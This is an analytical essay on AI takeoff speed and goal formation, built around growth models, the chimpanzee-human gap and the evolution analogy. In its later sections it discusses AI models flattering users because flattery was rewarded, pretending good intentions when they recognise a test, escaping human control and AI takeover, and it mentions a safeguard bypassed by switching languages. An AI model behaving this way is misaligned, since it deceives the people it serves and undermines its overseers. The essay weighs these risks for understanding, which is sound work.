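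Philippon's account concerns productivity, while Hanson's and Roodman's concern total output. But this difference doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Hanson's account contains past leaps that can be counted and averaged, while Roodman's describes one long acceleration, in which it makes no sense to ask how big the "next" leap will be.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson says his theory implies that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without the burst of modern behaviour that many researchers had placed around 50,000 years ago. He cites evidence that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that people in Jordan 20,000 years ago lived in a settlement resembling later farming villages. These finds count against a sudden burst, but they fit Roodman's continuous curve at least as well as Hanson's modes, so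 they don't settle which is right.

### Forecasts for AI and growth in 2026

Recent work on AI and growth uses these cases differently. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* treats AI as one more industrial revolution and estimates the size of its effect from the earlier ones. Another doubling of the growth rate, like the last two, would bring it to about 5% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) relies much more on a mechanism. It predicts that robots will build factories that build more robots, with a fairly gradual start because people would have to help make the first capable robots.

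The resulting forecasts are very far apart. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several and compares them with a historical trend of 2.07% a year. At the low end, a forecast based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu has AI adding only 0.12 percentage points to that rate. At the high end, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Both know the same economic history, but they disagree about how much work AI will take over and how soon.

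No large economy is growing at close to 30% a year in 2026. One study used past industrial revolutions because, as of August, there was still little direct evidence of how much AI was adding to productivity.

That is a problem for anyone who predicted an immediate boom, but it is weak evidence about what will happen by 2030. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by only 6% in the first year anyone would notice it, for example from 3% to 3.18%. The year before, the effect is less than a tenth of that. Ordinary statistics could not detect changes this small, so they might show no sign of a leap even two years before it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that official output figures may not measure a flood of new products well. It suggests that physical quantities such as buildings and manufactured goods would be easier to measure.

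### Who gets to choose the concept

Hanson and Yudkowsky never resolved the dispute about method that underlies the curves. Hanson groups humans, farming and industry together because growth sped up suddenly each time. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* he says that this grouping comes from research on innovation and economic growth, where, he later added, thousands of researchers had spent decades testing such concepts. In *Test Near, Apply Far* he argues for a general rule that a concept should first be shown to work on cases we know well, because anyone can invent one that makes sense of a distant event. For example, someone who explains the empty regions of the distant universe by a new kind of matter should look for some of that matter nearby before trusting the theory.

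Yudkowsky tested the rule on an earlier case by asking how Hanson would have foreseen the arrival of human intelligence using only concepts that someone could have tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that it was hard to say, and that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. The rule protects people from inventing theories to suit their conclusions, but those who follow it may have no adequate concept when something new happens.

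Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* argues that choosing a concept already takes causal reasoning. Hanson had said that the burden of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky replied that shape matters too, which we can see by picturing what happens when we try to pack a thin ten-foot pin. In the same way, he thought, we have to picture how farming and self-improving AI each produce growth before we can say whether "sudden speedups" is a useful category. He said that using past growth to predict growth from an AI that rewrites its own thinking is like working out how a bird would fly outside the atmosphere.

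Hanson answered that Yudkowsky's own scenario is a sudden speedup caused by a stronger feedback loop, and that economists have studied that kind of growth for decades. This seems right, though limited. Yudkowsky needed to explain how feedback turns into growth, and he admitted he had never thought to check his view against historical growth rates. He would claim only that things ought to speed up, without saying how much.

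But the concepts in Hanson's paper don't meet his own rule as clearly as he implies. Economists have tested ideas such as returns on investment on many countries and periods, but the idea that each new mode is over a hundred times faster than the last comes from the few transitions it is supposed to explain, so those transitions can't also test it. Roodman also notices that the equations have all the modes growing from the beginning, among our ape-like ancestors, but at first too small to see. If the equations are taken literally, a sector that doubled every 6.3 years until 2020 would have produced far less than one atom's worth of goods in Roman times. Hanson's suggestion that a mode can't begin until the economy is large enough avoids this absurdity, but it is a different model from the one he fitted.

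### Rerunning history

The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a "counterfactual resiliency test" for trends that lack a causal explanation. The test is whether the trend would still exist if history had gone slightly differently, in a way that could easily have happened. If a small accident would have destroyed the trend, there is little reason to expect it to continue.

Hanson's modes do better on this test than one might expect. If the Industrial Revolution had come a thousand years later, farming would have lasted for about 8.7 doublings instead of 7.6, which hardly changes the pattern. Farming itself would probably have begun anyway, because people took it up independently in at least six places, and a drought or epidemic in one wouldn't have stopped the others.

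The speed ratios are more doubtful. Industry started once, in Britain, so we have no second case to show how fast it would have grown under other conditions. If it had met a shortage of coal or a hostile government, it might have settled at a doubling time of forty years, and the ratio to farming would then be about 23 instead of 140. Hanson's model doesn't explain why that couldn't have happened. His general defence is that only a handful of changes in history were fundamental, and that most of the others either didn't matter much or were bound to happen at about that time and on about that scale. That may be true, but he would need to show it to pass Armstrong's test.

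Roodman's model allows for such accidents by treating actual history as one of many that the same process could have produced, including some in which an epidemic or a change of climate delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. This makes the model more resilient to bad luck, but not to a change in the process itself, such as people in rich countries having fewer children as they get richer.

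### A bomb is not an economic transition

In his 2023 essay, Hanson argued that past trends in his growth modes suggest the next transition will take roughly a decade. He considered that plenty of time for ordinary testing of computer systems to reveal that an AI has the wrong goals.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* responds by asking whether a 100-megaton nuclear bomb, dropped by accident on New York, would cause human extinction. To find out, you would work through the physics of the blast and the economics of losing a region 300 miles wide. You wouldn't object that the bomb would change the economy within minutes when past transitions took much longer. The essay suggests that people may know to ignore economic trends here only because they have already worked out what a bomb does. If so, they need to work out what AI does before deciding whether growth trends apply to it.

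Hanson could fairly say that his trend concerns leaps in productivity, and a bomb isn't one. The parallel therefore doesn't undermine his growth forecast, but it is a stronger objection to inferring safety from growth rates. The world economy might take ten years to transform while a particular AI system did something disastrous in an afternoon, just as factories spread over decades but a boiler could explode in a second. We can't infer from the length of a transition how quickly one of its products can do harm, or whether tests would catch the problem first.

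In the comments, Hanson replied that his critic called his estimates arbitrary but appealed only to uncertainty, without offering another basis for estimating rates. He added that the disaster requires several other unlikely assumptions, and that a critic can't cite an AI's superior intelligence to explain why its owners didn't notice its growth while it was still becoming intelligent. This last point is a strong objection to stories in which a weak system becomes overwhelmingly powerful without anyone seeing it grow. Another commenter answered that owners may miss the growth for more ordinary reasons, since companies have no reliable measure of dangerous abilities and often release software with bugs they haven't found.

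His demand for a rival estimate is fair when the question is how fast the economy will grow. It is less fair to people whose fear doesn't involve growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky as mainly expecting growth to stay at 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Until the last few seconds, the economic statistics in that scenario would look the same as in one where nothing went wrong.

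## What the gap between chimpanzees and humans shows about sudden jumps in ability

Growth figures measure economic output, so they are a poor guide to how suddenly a mind can improve. People on both sides of the takeoff dispute turn instead to human evolution, the only known case of an animal becoming able to do science. Some think it makes a sudden jump in AI more likely, while others think human ability jumped for reasons that don't apply to AI.

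### The argument and its second use

The argument for a jump has seven steps:

1. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by the standards of evolution. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* puts their last common ancestor at 7.43 million years ago, which is about the last 1% of the time that animals have had brains.
2. The two species still share most of their genes, and their brains have much the same parts.
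3. Humans are far more powerful than chimpanzees or any other animal.
4. Humans owe this power mainly to their intelligence.
5. So a small change in the design of a mind can make it far more capable.
6. AI developers search for better designs in much the way that evolution did.
7. So a small change in design could make AI far more capable too, and within a short time.

Hardly anyone disputes the first three steps, and most replies challenge the fourth or the sixth. The argument concludes only that AI *could* make a sudden jump in ability. Showing that it probably will takes more than one case, because we picked chimpanzees and humans for how they turned out, and a great many other pairs of species have evolved separately for a few million years without either making such a jump.

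The same facts can also serve as a substitution test against a reassuring argument about AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world almost as much. If so, the world would get some warning. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected that chimpanzees are a plain counterexample, because they have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but not 10% of the human effect on the environment.

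This second use requires the evidence to show much less. One case is enough to refute the claim that small differences in design never make large differences in effect, but not the claim that they seldom do. Christiano's position is closer to the weaker claim. He accepts that humans are an exception to the usual pattern of technology and offers an explanation.

### How different the human brain is

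The most obvious difference between chimpanzee and human brains is size. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, our relative *Australopithecus* had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, much like a great ape's, and over the past three million years brain size grew to between 1,350 and 1,500 cubic centimetres in *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals.

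Neuron counts differ by a similar factor. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion for humans, 33 billion for gorillas and 28 billion for chimpanzees. The often-repeated human figure is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) puts the range at 61 to 99 billion, which would give humans roughly 2 to 3.5 times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

Total neuron count can be misleading, though. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, possibly because of something unusual about how elephants sense and move. The elephant's cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of what we call thinking, has only 5.6 billion neurons, while a human's has about 18 billion.

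Apart from its total number of neurons, the human brain looks ordinary for a primate. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected share of them in the cortex. Some other primates have a higher share. Our ancestors may simply have found a way around the energy limits that stop other apes from feeding a bigger brain. These findings don't support the idea that human intelligence depends on a special new organ, but they don't rule out an important new circuit, because counting cells can't detect changes in wiring.

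The brain also did not triple in one step. Researchers who study fossil skulls disagree about how even the growth was. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that most of it happened gradually within species and that it sped up in the more recent ones. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues instead that the growth was uneven, with long periods without change. Either way, the tripling took three million years, or about 150,000 generations of twenty years each. On average, brain size doubled every 1.9 million years or so.

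Brain size also matches human achievement poorly. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall relative from Indonesia, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out. Average human brain size peaked at 1,499 cubic centimetres late in the Old Stone Age and has since shrunk. Farming, writing, industry and the moon landings all came after that peak, so most of the achievements that make the third step of the argument impressive happened while brains were getting slightly smaller.

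### What people learn from each other

The usual explanation is that humans began to accumulate culture. Many animals have traditions, but a culture is cumulative only if its members keep building on what earlier members devised. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes this as a ratchet, and some definitions also require that no one person could have invented the results alone.

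Other animals get closer to this than people used to think. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing sand off sweet potatoes in a stream. As *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* recounts, within a decade the macaques were washing their potatoes in seawater between bites, perhaps for the taste, and by the 1980s some were digging private pools to keep scroungers from seeing them. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) showed that chimpanzees can learn from others a skill they had failed to work out for themselves. According to *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees*, humans differ mainly in how faithfully they imitate and in how often they experiment, invent and spread the results.

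Experiments with people support this. Researchers have had chains of volunteers make paper airplanes, hand-axes or baskets, with each person learning from the one before. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews such studies and finds that designs are more likely to improve along the chain if people can teach or talk, and if groups are larger. The volunteers don't need to understand why a design works, as long as they copy the successful ones.

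A gradual improvement in copying accuracy could have had a sudden effect. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of learners will lose the skill at the tenth attempt on average. At 95% it lasts until the twentieth, and at 99% until the hundredth. Each small gain in accuracy therefore extends the life of the skill by more than the last, giving later learners more time to improve it. Real groups don't depend on a single chain, which is one reason larger groups keep more skills.

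Individual intelligence still matters, since a chimpanzee raised with access to human knowledge doesn't become an engineer. But the fourth step of the argument should be reworded to say that humans owe their power both to brains that can take part in accumulating knowledge and to the knowledge itself, which took a very long time to accumulate. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture to roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago, when people were making tools, such as stone-tipped spears, that are extremely hard to learn to make by watching. Even if the latest date is right, knowledge had been accumulating for over 100,000 years before anyone farmed.

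### Christiano: evolution wasn't trying to build scientists

Christiano's essay, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, explains the gap by arguing that designing technology, doing science and building up culture are of little use to a chimpanzee. Natural selection therefore did almost nothing to improve those abilities in chimpanzees, and some simple change might improve them a great deal.

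He adds that evolution selects for an ability because of its immediate benefits, not because it will let a creature's distant descendants dominate the planet. Culture also benefits whole groups, while selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know. When circumstances changed and these abilities became advantageous, evolution could quickly start selecting for them. The abrupt progress was in traits that had not been under selection before, while traits already being selected for improved gradually.

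Developers, by contrast, want AI to be useful throughout its development. If a simple change would make their systems much more useful, they will probably look for it early and find it when it still helps only modestly. Christiano therefore expects AI's usefulness to rise without a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

Christiano's term "slow takeoff" may sound more comforting than he intended. He defines it as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the fastest rate the world economy has sustained. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a few years of such growth would come before the main upheaval, or whether little would change before it.

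### Replies to Christiano

Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who wrote *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, thinks Christiano's explanation depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo gives a 50% chance. The second is that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AIs, which he gives a 30% chance. If the claims are independent, there is a 15% chance that both are true. Ngo says his estimates are rough guesses, and he came away only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

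On the first claim, Ngo asks why no other animal has anything like human language or teaching. Perhaps, as Christiano supposes, selection never favoured the necessary skills directly, since language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and listeners need some protection from liars. Ngo gives this a 45% chance of being the main explanation, and he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. But he gives 40% to the explanation that culture isn't worth much until a species is already clever or sociable enough, and 15% to the explanation that the skills are too complex to evolve before then. Either of these would allow something similar in AI, where adding one ingredient suddenly makes all the others more valuable.

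Ngo doubts the second claim because of the history of research. Computer scientists largely gave up on neural networks, the basis of today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book critical of them. Ngo also points out that developers set up a training process and get whatever it produces, rather than designing a modern AI system in detail, so they may want an ability and still fail to train for it. They may also train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the rest follows, in which case they would overlook the same things evolution did. If an idea works better with more computing power, the longer researchers overlook it, the bigger the jump in ability when they find it.

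But people can also make AI progress more gradual. As Ngo notes, an animal has to do everything for itself to survive, whereas people can do the parts of a job that an AI still can't. A system that handles nine-tenths of a job is already worth paying for. Christiano's argument depends on developers noticing most big improvements early, and commercial pressure gives them a good reason to look.

Yudkowsky replies that it matters little what evolution was selecting for, because humans show what kinds of design are possible. With relatively few genetic changes, natural selection turned a chimpanzee-like ape into a species that could eventually build nuclear power stations. He concludes that there must be changes that extend an ability to many new areas at once, regardless of what process finds them. He accuses Christiano of explaining away the one clear case and then returning to smooth progress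 as the default without arguing for it.

That is a fair complaint about the default, but it doesn't establish a jump either. Yudkowsky concedes in the same reply that nobody was optimizing chimpanzees or humans for general ability, so we should expect the curve to look at least somewhat different when developers do. We can't infer from the existence of a powerful design whether they will find it in one step or after many useful approximations.

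### Pope: AI training already passes on what it learns

Pope's point about learning being lost with each generation, discussed earlier, is also an objection to expecting a sudden jump in AI ability. Human knowledge began to accumulate once people could pass on part of what they learned, and he argues that AI developers have already removed the obstacle that humans overcame.

Pope estimates that culture moves about 100,000 times faster than evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 of what a brain learns survives as culture. He assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second for the twenty years of a generation, or about 1.2 billion updates for each one evolution makes. He considers the estimate conservative because he thinks a brain's update probably also takes in more information than one round of selection. The two are hard to compare, so the exact multiple is uncertain, but even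 if it were a thousand times smaller, culture would still move about 100 times faster.

AI developers leave no such gap. They spend most of their computing power on training one large model and keep what it learns, rather than training millions of tiny models and deleting each one, keeping only a hint about how to build the next. They do start again with the next model, but Pope argues that this wastes comparatively little because each model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If each uses four times as much, all the earlier models together used a third as much as the newest, so reusing all of that computing power would add only a third to the newest model's total.

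Pope compares this to a car company whose vehicles sometimes explode, which makes engineers at other companies worry that theirs will too. The cars explode because insane space clowns run the company and fit landmines in place of hubcaps, so other car makers can learn nothing from it except not to do the same. Similarly, he thinks that if we understand why human ability jumped, and that cause is missing from AI, we can learn nothing from human evolution about how fast AI will improve. He thinks AI might still take off quickly, either by speeding up AI research or by gathering new data for itself, but he expects the change to be less abrupt than the human one.

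Several of Pope's critics replied that animals also pass on what they learn, as the potato-washing macaques show, so the mere existence of a channel can't explain why only one species took off. Pope answered that other animals' channels are saturated, meaning that each generation hands on about as much as it received, while human knowledge keeps growing. This describes the difference better, but it doesn't explain what let human knowledge start growing.

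The jump in human ability has many possible explanations, including language, larger groups, fire and competition to outwit other people, and these would have different implications for AI. One critic compared language to adding modems to an old telephone line, which suddenly lets it carry far more without any change to the wires. If the human jump was like that, AI systems could also jump in ability through a change in how they use what they already have.

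Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, thinks Pope has explained only part of what makes knowledge grow. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he argues that progress needs people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope covers the sharing, which language models already do well. But mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. When Byrnes wrote, public AI models could assess an idea within a conversation but couldn't permanently correct what they had learned as a result.

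This is probably the best reply to Pope, because AI has something quite like the animals whose learning dies with them. If you explain something new to a chatbot and then start a new conversation, the model itself has learned nothing. Developers can add notes that carry over, or train the next model on the results, but much of what models work out while people use them never reaches later models. Agents can also start sharing what they work out in ways nobody planned, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. Nobody knows how much faster AI would improve if all this accumulated, and the speedup needn't be anywhere near Pope's factor of 100,000.

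Training has also changed since Pope wrote in 2023. Developers now have models reason at length about a problem before an update, and one of Pope's readers asked whether that brings back the two-speed arrangement he thought no sensible developer would use. Another reader pointed out that, unlike a newborn, the model doesn't start each problem from scratch, and that training can use the content of the reasoning as well as the result. Training now resembles evolution more than it did in 2023, but still only loosely.

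### The answer depends on which level you compare

Much of this dispute comes from people matching different parts of evolution to different parts of AI. These parts are an outer process that builds a learner, an inner process in which the learner thinks and learns, and the learner's effects on the world.

| Level | Human evolution | AI | What the human case suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Natural selection changes genes | Developers choose designs and training changes the model | Little reason to expect a jump, if developers test for the abilities that selection ignored |
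| Inner process | A brain learns during a lifetime | A trained model reasons and works on tasks | A jump is possible if learning that used to disappear starts to accumulate |
| Effects | Tools, farming, cities, spacecraft | Research, work and influence in the world | Modest changes in the learner can have enormous effects |

The original argument switches between levels. The change is considered small because few genes and few million years separate us from chimpanzees, which is a measurement of the outer process. The result is considered huge because of what people have built, which is an effect. The human brain lies between these two levels, and it is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, a difference that is neither tiny nor miraculous.

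How sudden a change looks also depends on the level at which we measure it. Yudkowsky notes that humans went from poor to barely adequate at improving their mental tools in the last 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms. If the 600-million-year history of animal brains were scaled down to ten years of AI development, those 10,000 years would last about an hour and a half. On this comparison, AI might go from mediocre to overwhelming in an afternoon. But 10,000 years is also about 500 human generations, each of which added a little to what its parents knew. An AI that improved in a similar series of steps would give its developers many chances to notice. How long those steps would take depends on how fast the AI learns and how soon its results reach the next version, and we can't work out either from human history.

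Christiano and Pope are mostly right about the outer process, where human evolution is a poor guide to how steadily developers will make progress. Yudkowsky is right about the effects. Pope and Byrnes disagree about the inner process, and who is right depends on what AI systems can do with their own learning, which has been changing quickly.

### What the benchmarks show so far

By late 2026 there is data to check these arguments against. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, reported in September that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, it gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and above the earlier trend. Less than a week later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch reported that OpenAI's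 newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

So far this looks more like Christiano's picture than Yudkowsky's. Five points is about four months of progress at the usual rate, far less than the gap between chimpanzees and humans. A score above the trend also fits METR's finding that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's research. Pope thought such a speedup was one of two ways a fast takeoff could still happen.

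But a steady index is limited evidence. It combines many benchmarks, so a leap in one ability may barely move it, and it leaves out abilities that nobody has thought to test. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander reports Yudkowsky's view that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once you know which measure to graph.

More importantly, a score can rise smoothly while its effect changes abruptly. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons sets off the next. If every thousand neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold in the same number of generations. A graph of the multiplication factor would show only a gradual rise from 0.999 to 1.001.

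Mathematics has already gone through something like this. In January 2025, Byrnes could still write that no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. At 14 points a year, the index has risen by about 25 points since then. Over the same period, AI went from no such proofs to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, guided by a mathematician, and to OpenAI's hundreds of results, most of them from a single prompt. The index rose steadily, while the number of famous problems solved stayed at zero for a long time and then increased rapidly.

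Mathematics may be a special case, because a program like Lean can check whether an AI's proof is right. Byrnes notes that nothing similar exists for military strategy or running a business, so abilities there may improve more slowly, or their improvement may be harder to detect. But the fossil record gives some reason not to rely on a single reassuring trend. Brain volume is the closest thing we have to a measure of our ancestors' abilities. It rose for millions of years, levelled off and then dipped slightly, so shortly before people invented farming, anyone tracking it would have concluded that progress had stopped.

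## What natural selection and AI experiments show about goals

Developers need to know what an AI will try to do, as well as how fast it will improve. The simplest reassuring argument is that a system trained for a goal will end up with that goal, so a model trained to be helpful will have the goal of helping. Natural selection is an obvious test of this argument because it has produced minds as capable as ours.

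### Contraception and sweeteners

For as long as there has been life, natural selection has favoured *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts the genes a creature passes on itself and the extra copies its relatives pass on with its help. Yet people do not want above all to spread their genes, as they would if the reassurance were right. They use contraception, and hardly any men are eager to donate to sperm banks. People also buy sucralose, which tastes like sugar but supplies almost no energy, although the taste for sugar evolved because sugar supplies energy.

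Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, build a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) around this parallel. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains the mechanism using squirrels. A squirrel that stored nuts to have descendants would need to understand winter, hunger and mating. Its ancestors had to survive the winter before they had brains that could do this, so natural selection produced only an urge to bury nuts. The urge works, but squirrels seem to lose 70% or more of what they bury. Similarly, beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore a visible leak if an experimenter has silenced it.

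Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) describes an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that works out where to live for the good of your descendants. If losing your taste in art would put off potential mates, you would also be made more attractive to them. A creature that wanted only fitness would accept. It would also willingly die if something then used its atoms to spread its genes as efficiently as possible.

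Sucralose is the weaker of the two examples. In rich countries, eating too much is a more common problem than eating too little, so replacing sugar with sucralose may help someone pass on their genes. The example shows that people want sweetness for its own sake, but not that this desire leads them away from reproducing. Contraception does show a desire having that effect, because people who use it usually know they are preventing pregnancy.

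One objection is that selection never trained anyone for fitness, because fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. When soot blackened the trees of industrial England, birds ate the pale peppered moths and dark ones became common. When the air cleared, the pale ones came back. Selection favoured one colour and then the other, and we use "fitness" to summarise both. In the same way, selection gave humans particular desires, such as those for sex and for the company and safety of children, and people still have them.

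That description of selection is fair, but it doesn't support the reassurance, because developers also reward particular outputs in particular situations. "Being helpful" is their summary of what those outputs have in common, and a system could learn the particular habits without learning to be helpful in general.

The test therefore refutes the reassurance as a general rule, even though Yudkowsky and Soares chose a case that suited them. They also argue in the book that a mature AI's goals will be practically impossible to predict and almost certain to conflict with ours, but one exception can't establish that.

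### Whether humans count as a failure

According to the opposite argument, a trained system's goals will drift disastrously from what its training rewarded. Human goals did drift from what natural selection rewarded, but it is hard to see how this was a disaster for the spread of human genes, since there are now more than eight billion people.

Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) argues that humans are a spectacular success by evolution's standard. It roughly estimates that they have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical great ape species. Cannell counts only success by that standard, so whether people think about their genes doesn't matter. He adds that if intelligence tended to make species lose interest in reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier civilizations that had lost interest, such as cities built by dinosaurs or elephants.

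The missing ruins are weak evidence. As Cannell acknowledges, we could not have found ourselves in a lineage that had already died out this way. We also know of no other species that got far enough to run the risk.

Critics of the essay mainly object to its measure of success. Selection favours genes that become more common *relative to their rivals*, even if the species shrinks. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10% more surviving offspring than non-carriers, but harms the whole population, so that everyone has 30% fewer offspring once all of them carry it. Carriers do better than non-carriers at every stage, so the gene spreads. Once everyone has it, each generation is 77% as large as the last (1.1 × 0.7), and after ten generations about 7% of the population is left.

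People look much less successful by the relative standard. Those with the most freedom to choose how many children they have often choose to have few, knowing that others will have more. One of Cannell's readers replied that this corrects itself, since groups that have few children shrink and others take their place. Another doubted that selection could act fast enough, because the culture that lowers birth rates spreads faster than genes do.

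Grace broadens the standard further in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* She suggests that selection in its widest sense favours whatever keeps existing, and that humans, who might one day spread to other galaxies, are "weirdly aligned" with it. The best reply, from a reader, was that surviving and expanding are useful for almost any goal, so humans would want to do both whether or not selection had made continued existence their goal. Similarly, showing that an AI was very good at continuing to exist would do little to reassure people who had trained it to be helpful.

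Soares accepts that people love their children but doesn't think this weakens his argument. He argues that parents would still love a child whose DNA was somehow replaced with silicon, so it isn't the genes they love. He expects the gap between what people love and what spreads their genes to widen as people gain more control over their world, and he expects the same of an AI whose goals only partly overlap with ours. He presents this prediction as more open to argument than his point about parental love, which is sensible because the gap has so far done little to limit the spread of human genes.

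The human case can't settle whether the warning is right. The drift was real, but whether it was disastrous depends on whether we count people, shares of the gene pool or desires, and on how long we wait before judging. Contraception is thousands of years old, but it has been cheap and reliable for only about three generations.

### How closely training controls what a system learns

Some critics think it is a mistake to compare natural selection with AI training. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that selection can act only on the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing that a creature learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual way of training AI, adjusts every one of a model's billions of internal numbers. Pope makes a similar objection about the human jump in ability.

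They consider human learning a better parallel because, like AI training, it changes the network that produces the behaviour. They argue that people do get what they train for. For example, if you raise a child in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, you can predict that the child will grow up to think so too.

This is a poor example, because the medieval Church condemned lending at interest, yet merchants who had grown up with that teaching hid the interest in currency exchanges. Some of them no doubt believed that usury was wrong, but in practice the merchants had learned which transactions would count as usury.

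The difference in mechanism still supports the reassurance. A process that can adjust every part of a model is much more likely to remove an unwanted habit than one that depends on a chance mutation. But precision doesn't help when two goals earn the same reward. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* points out that "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" both fit the training data. It argues that chatbots flatter users, even when this feeds a delusion, because of this ambiguity and because flattery was rewarded.

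Language models also differ from squirrels in the order in which they acquire concepts and motives. Squirrels had no concept of winter, so selection could only give them an urge to bury nuts. As people who trust current models point out, a language model already knows what "helpful" means when its developers start training it to be an assistant, so they can try to tie its motives to that concept. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* emphasizes this advantage, while accepting that a model can understand its developers' intentions without sharing them. The advantage deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it removes the reason squirrels ended up with a crude urge.

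The essay's preferred parallel is dog breeding. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as developers choose a model's data and rewards. Most breeds rarely attack people unprompted. Christiano had earlier argued, similarly, that people carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably stay that way across the current range of human abilities, though he thought the process might fail far beyond that range.

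Dogs are a closer match to AI than wild animals are, but anyone who picks them as an example also knows how they turned out. Breeders have had unwelcome surprises too, such as flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe. The essay itself imagines superintelligent dogs replacing humanity with owners who would play with them more.

### What developers can do that selection couldn't

AI developers can examine their results and change their plans, which natural selection could not do. In his review of the book, the philosopher Will MacAskill writes that developers can watch a model in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave, and use interpretability tools to study what is going on inside it. He says they can also train against a desire for power, whereas selection strongly favored the desire to multiply. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled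 Questions*, adds that developers have to sell useful products and obey laws.

Bensinger, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that developers have many tools that evolution lacked, but doubts they will be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He says the book uses evolution only to show that the link between what training rewards and what a much smarter mind ends up wanting is complicated by default. He then restates the argument without evolution, saying that training for success tends to produce many internal drives that happen to balance out in training, that today's models show signs of such drives, and that developers patch the symptoms without understanding the causes. His example of a bad patch is a safeguard that fails when the user switches to Portuguese.

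MacAskill replies that this might show that current methods are insufficient, but not that everything people could still do, with extra time and help from AI, will be insufficient too. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at around 1–10%, so he and Bensinger both consider the danger serious. They disagree about whether disaster is overwhelmingly likely, and the human case is far too ambiguous to decide that.

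More tests may not show how an AI would act if it could escape human control. People's desires stopped matching what helps them reproduce when technology gave them options that their ancestors never had. The equivalent for an AI would be a real chance to escape, which developers can't safely offer. They can stage a fake one, but a capable model may notice that it is implausible. A model that knows it is in a test can pretend to have good intentions, as the captive in *On Fleshling Safety* does. This problem doesn't arise in natural selection, which depends on how many descendants an animal actually has.

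Barnett and colleagues reply that AI won't go from powerless to unstoppable in one step. Microsoft, for example, is already hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in that middle range, where people can notice and correct problems, and they credit such repeated correction with making OpenAI's models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The book's supplement compares AI to dragons that will roast their captors once they mature, however slowly they grow, but Barnett and colleagues reasonably object that nobody knows how dragons respond to training.

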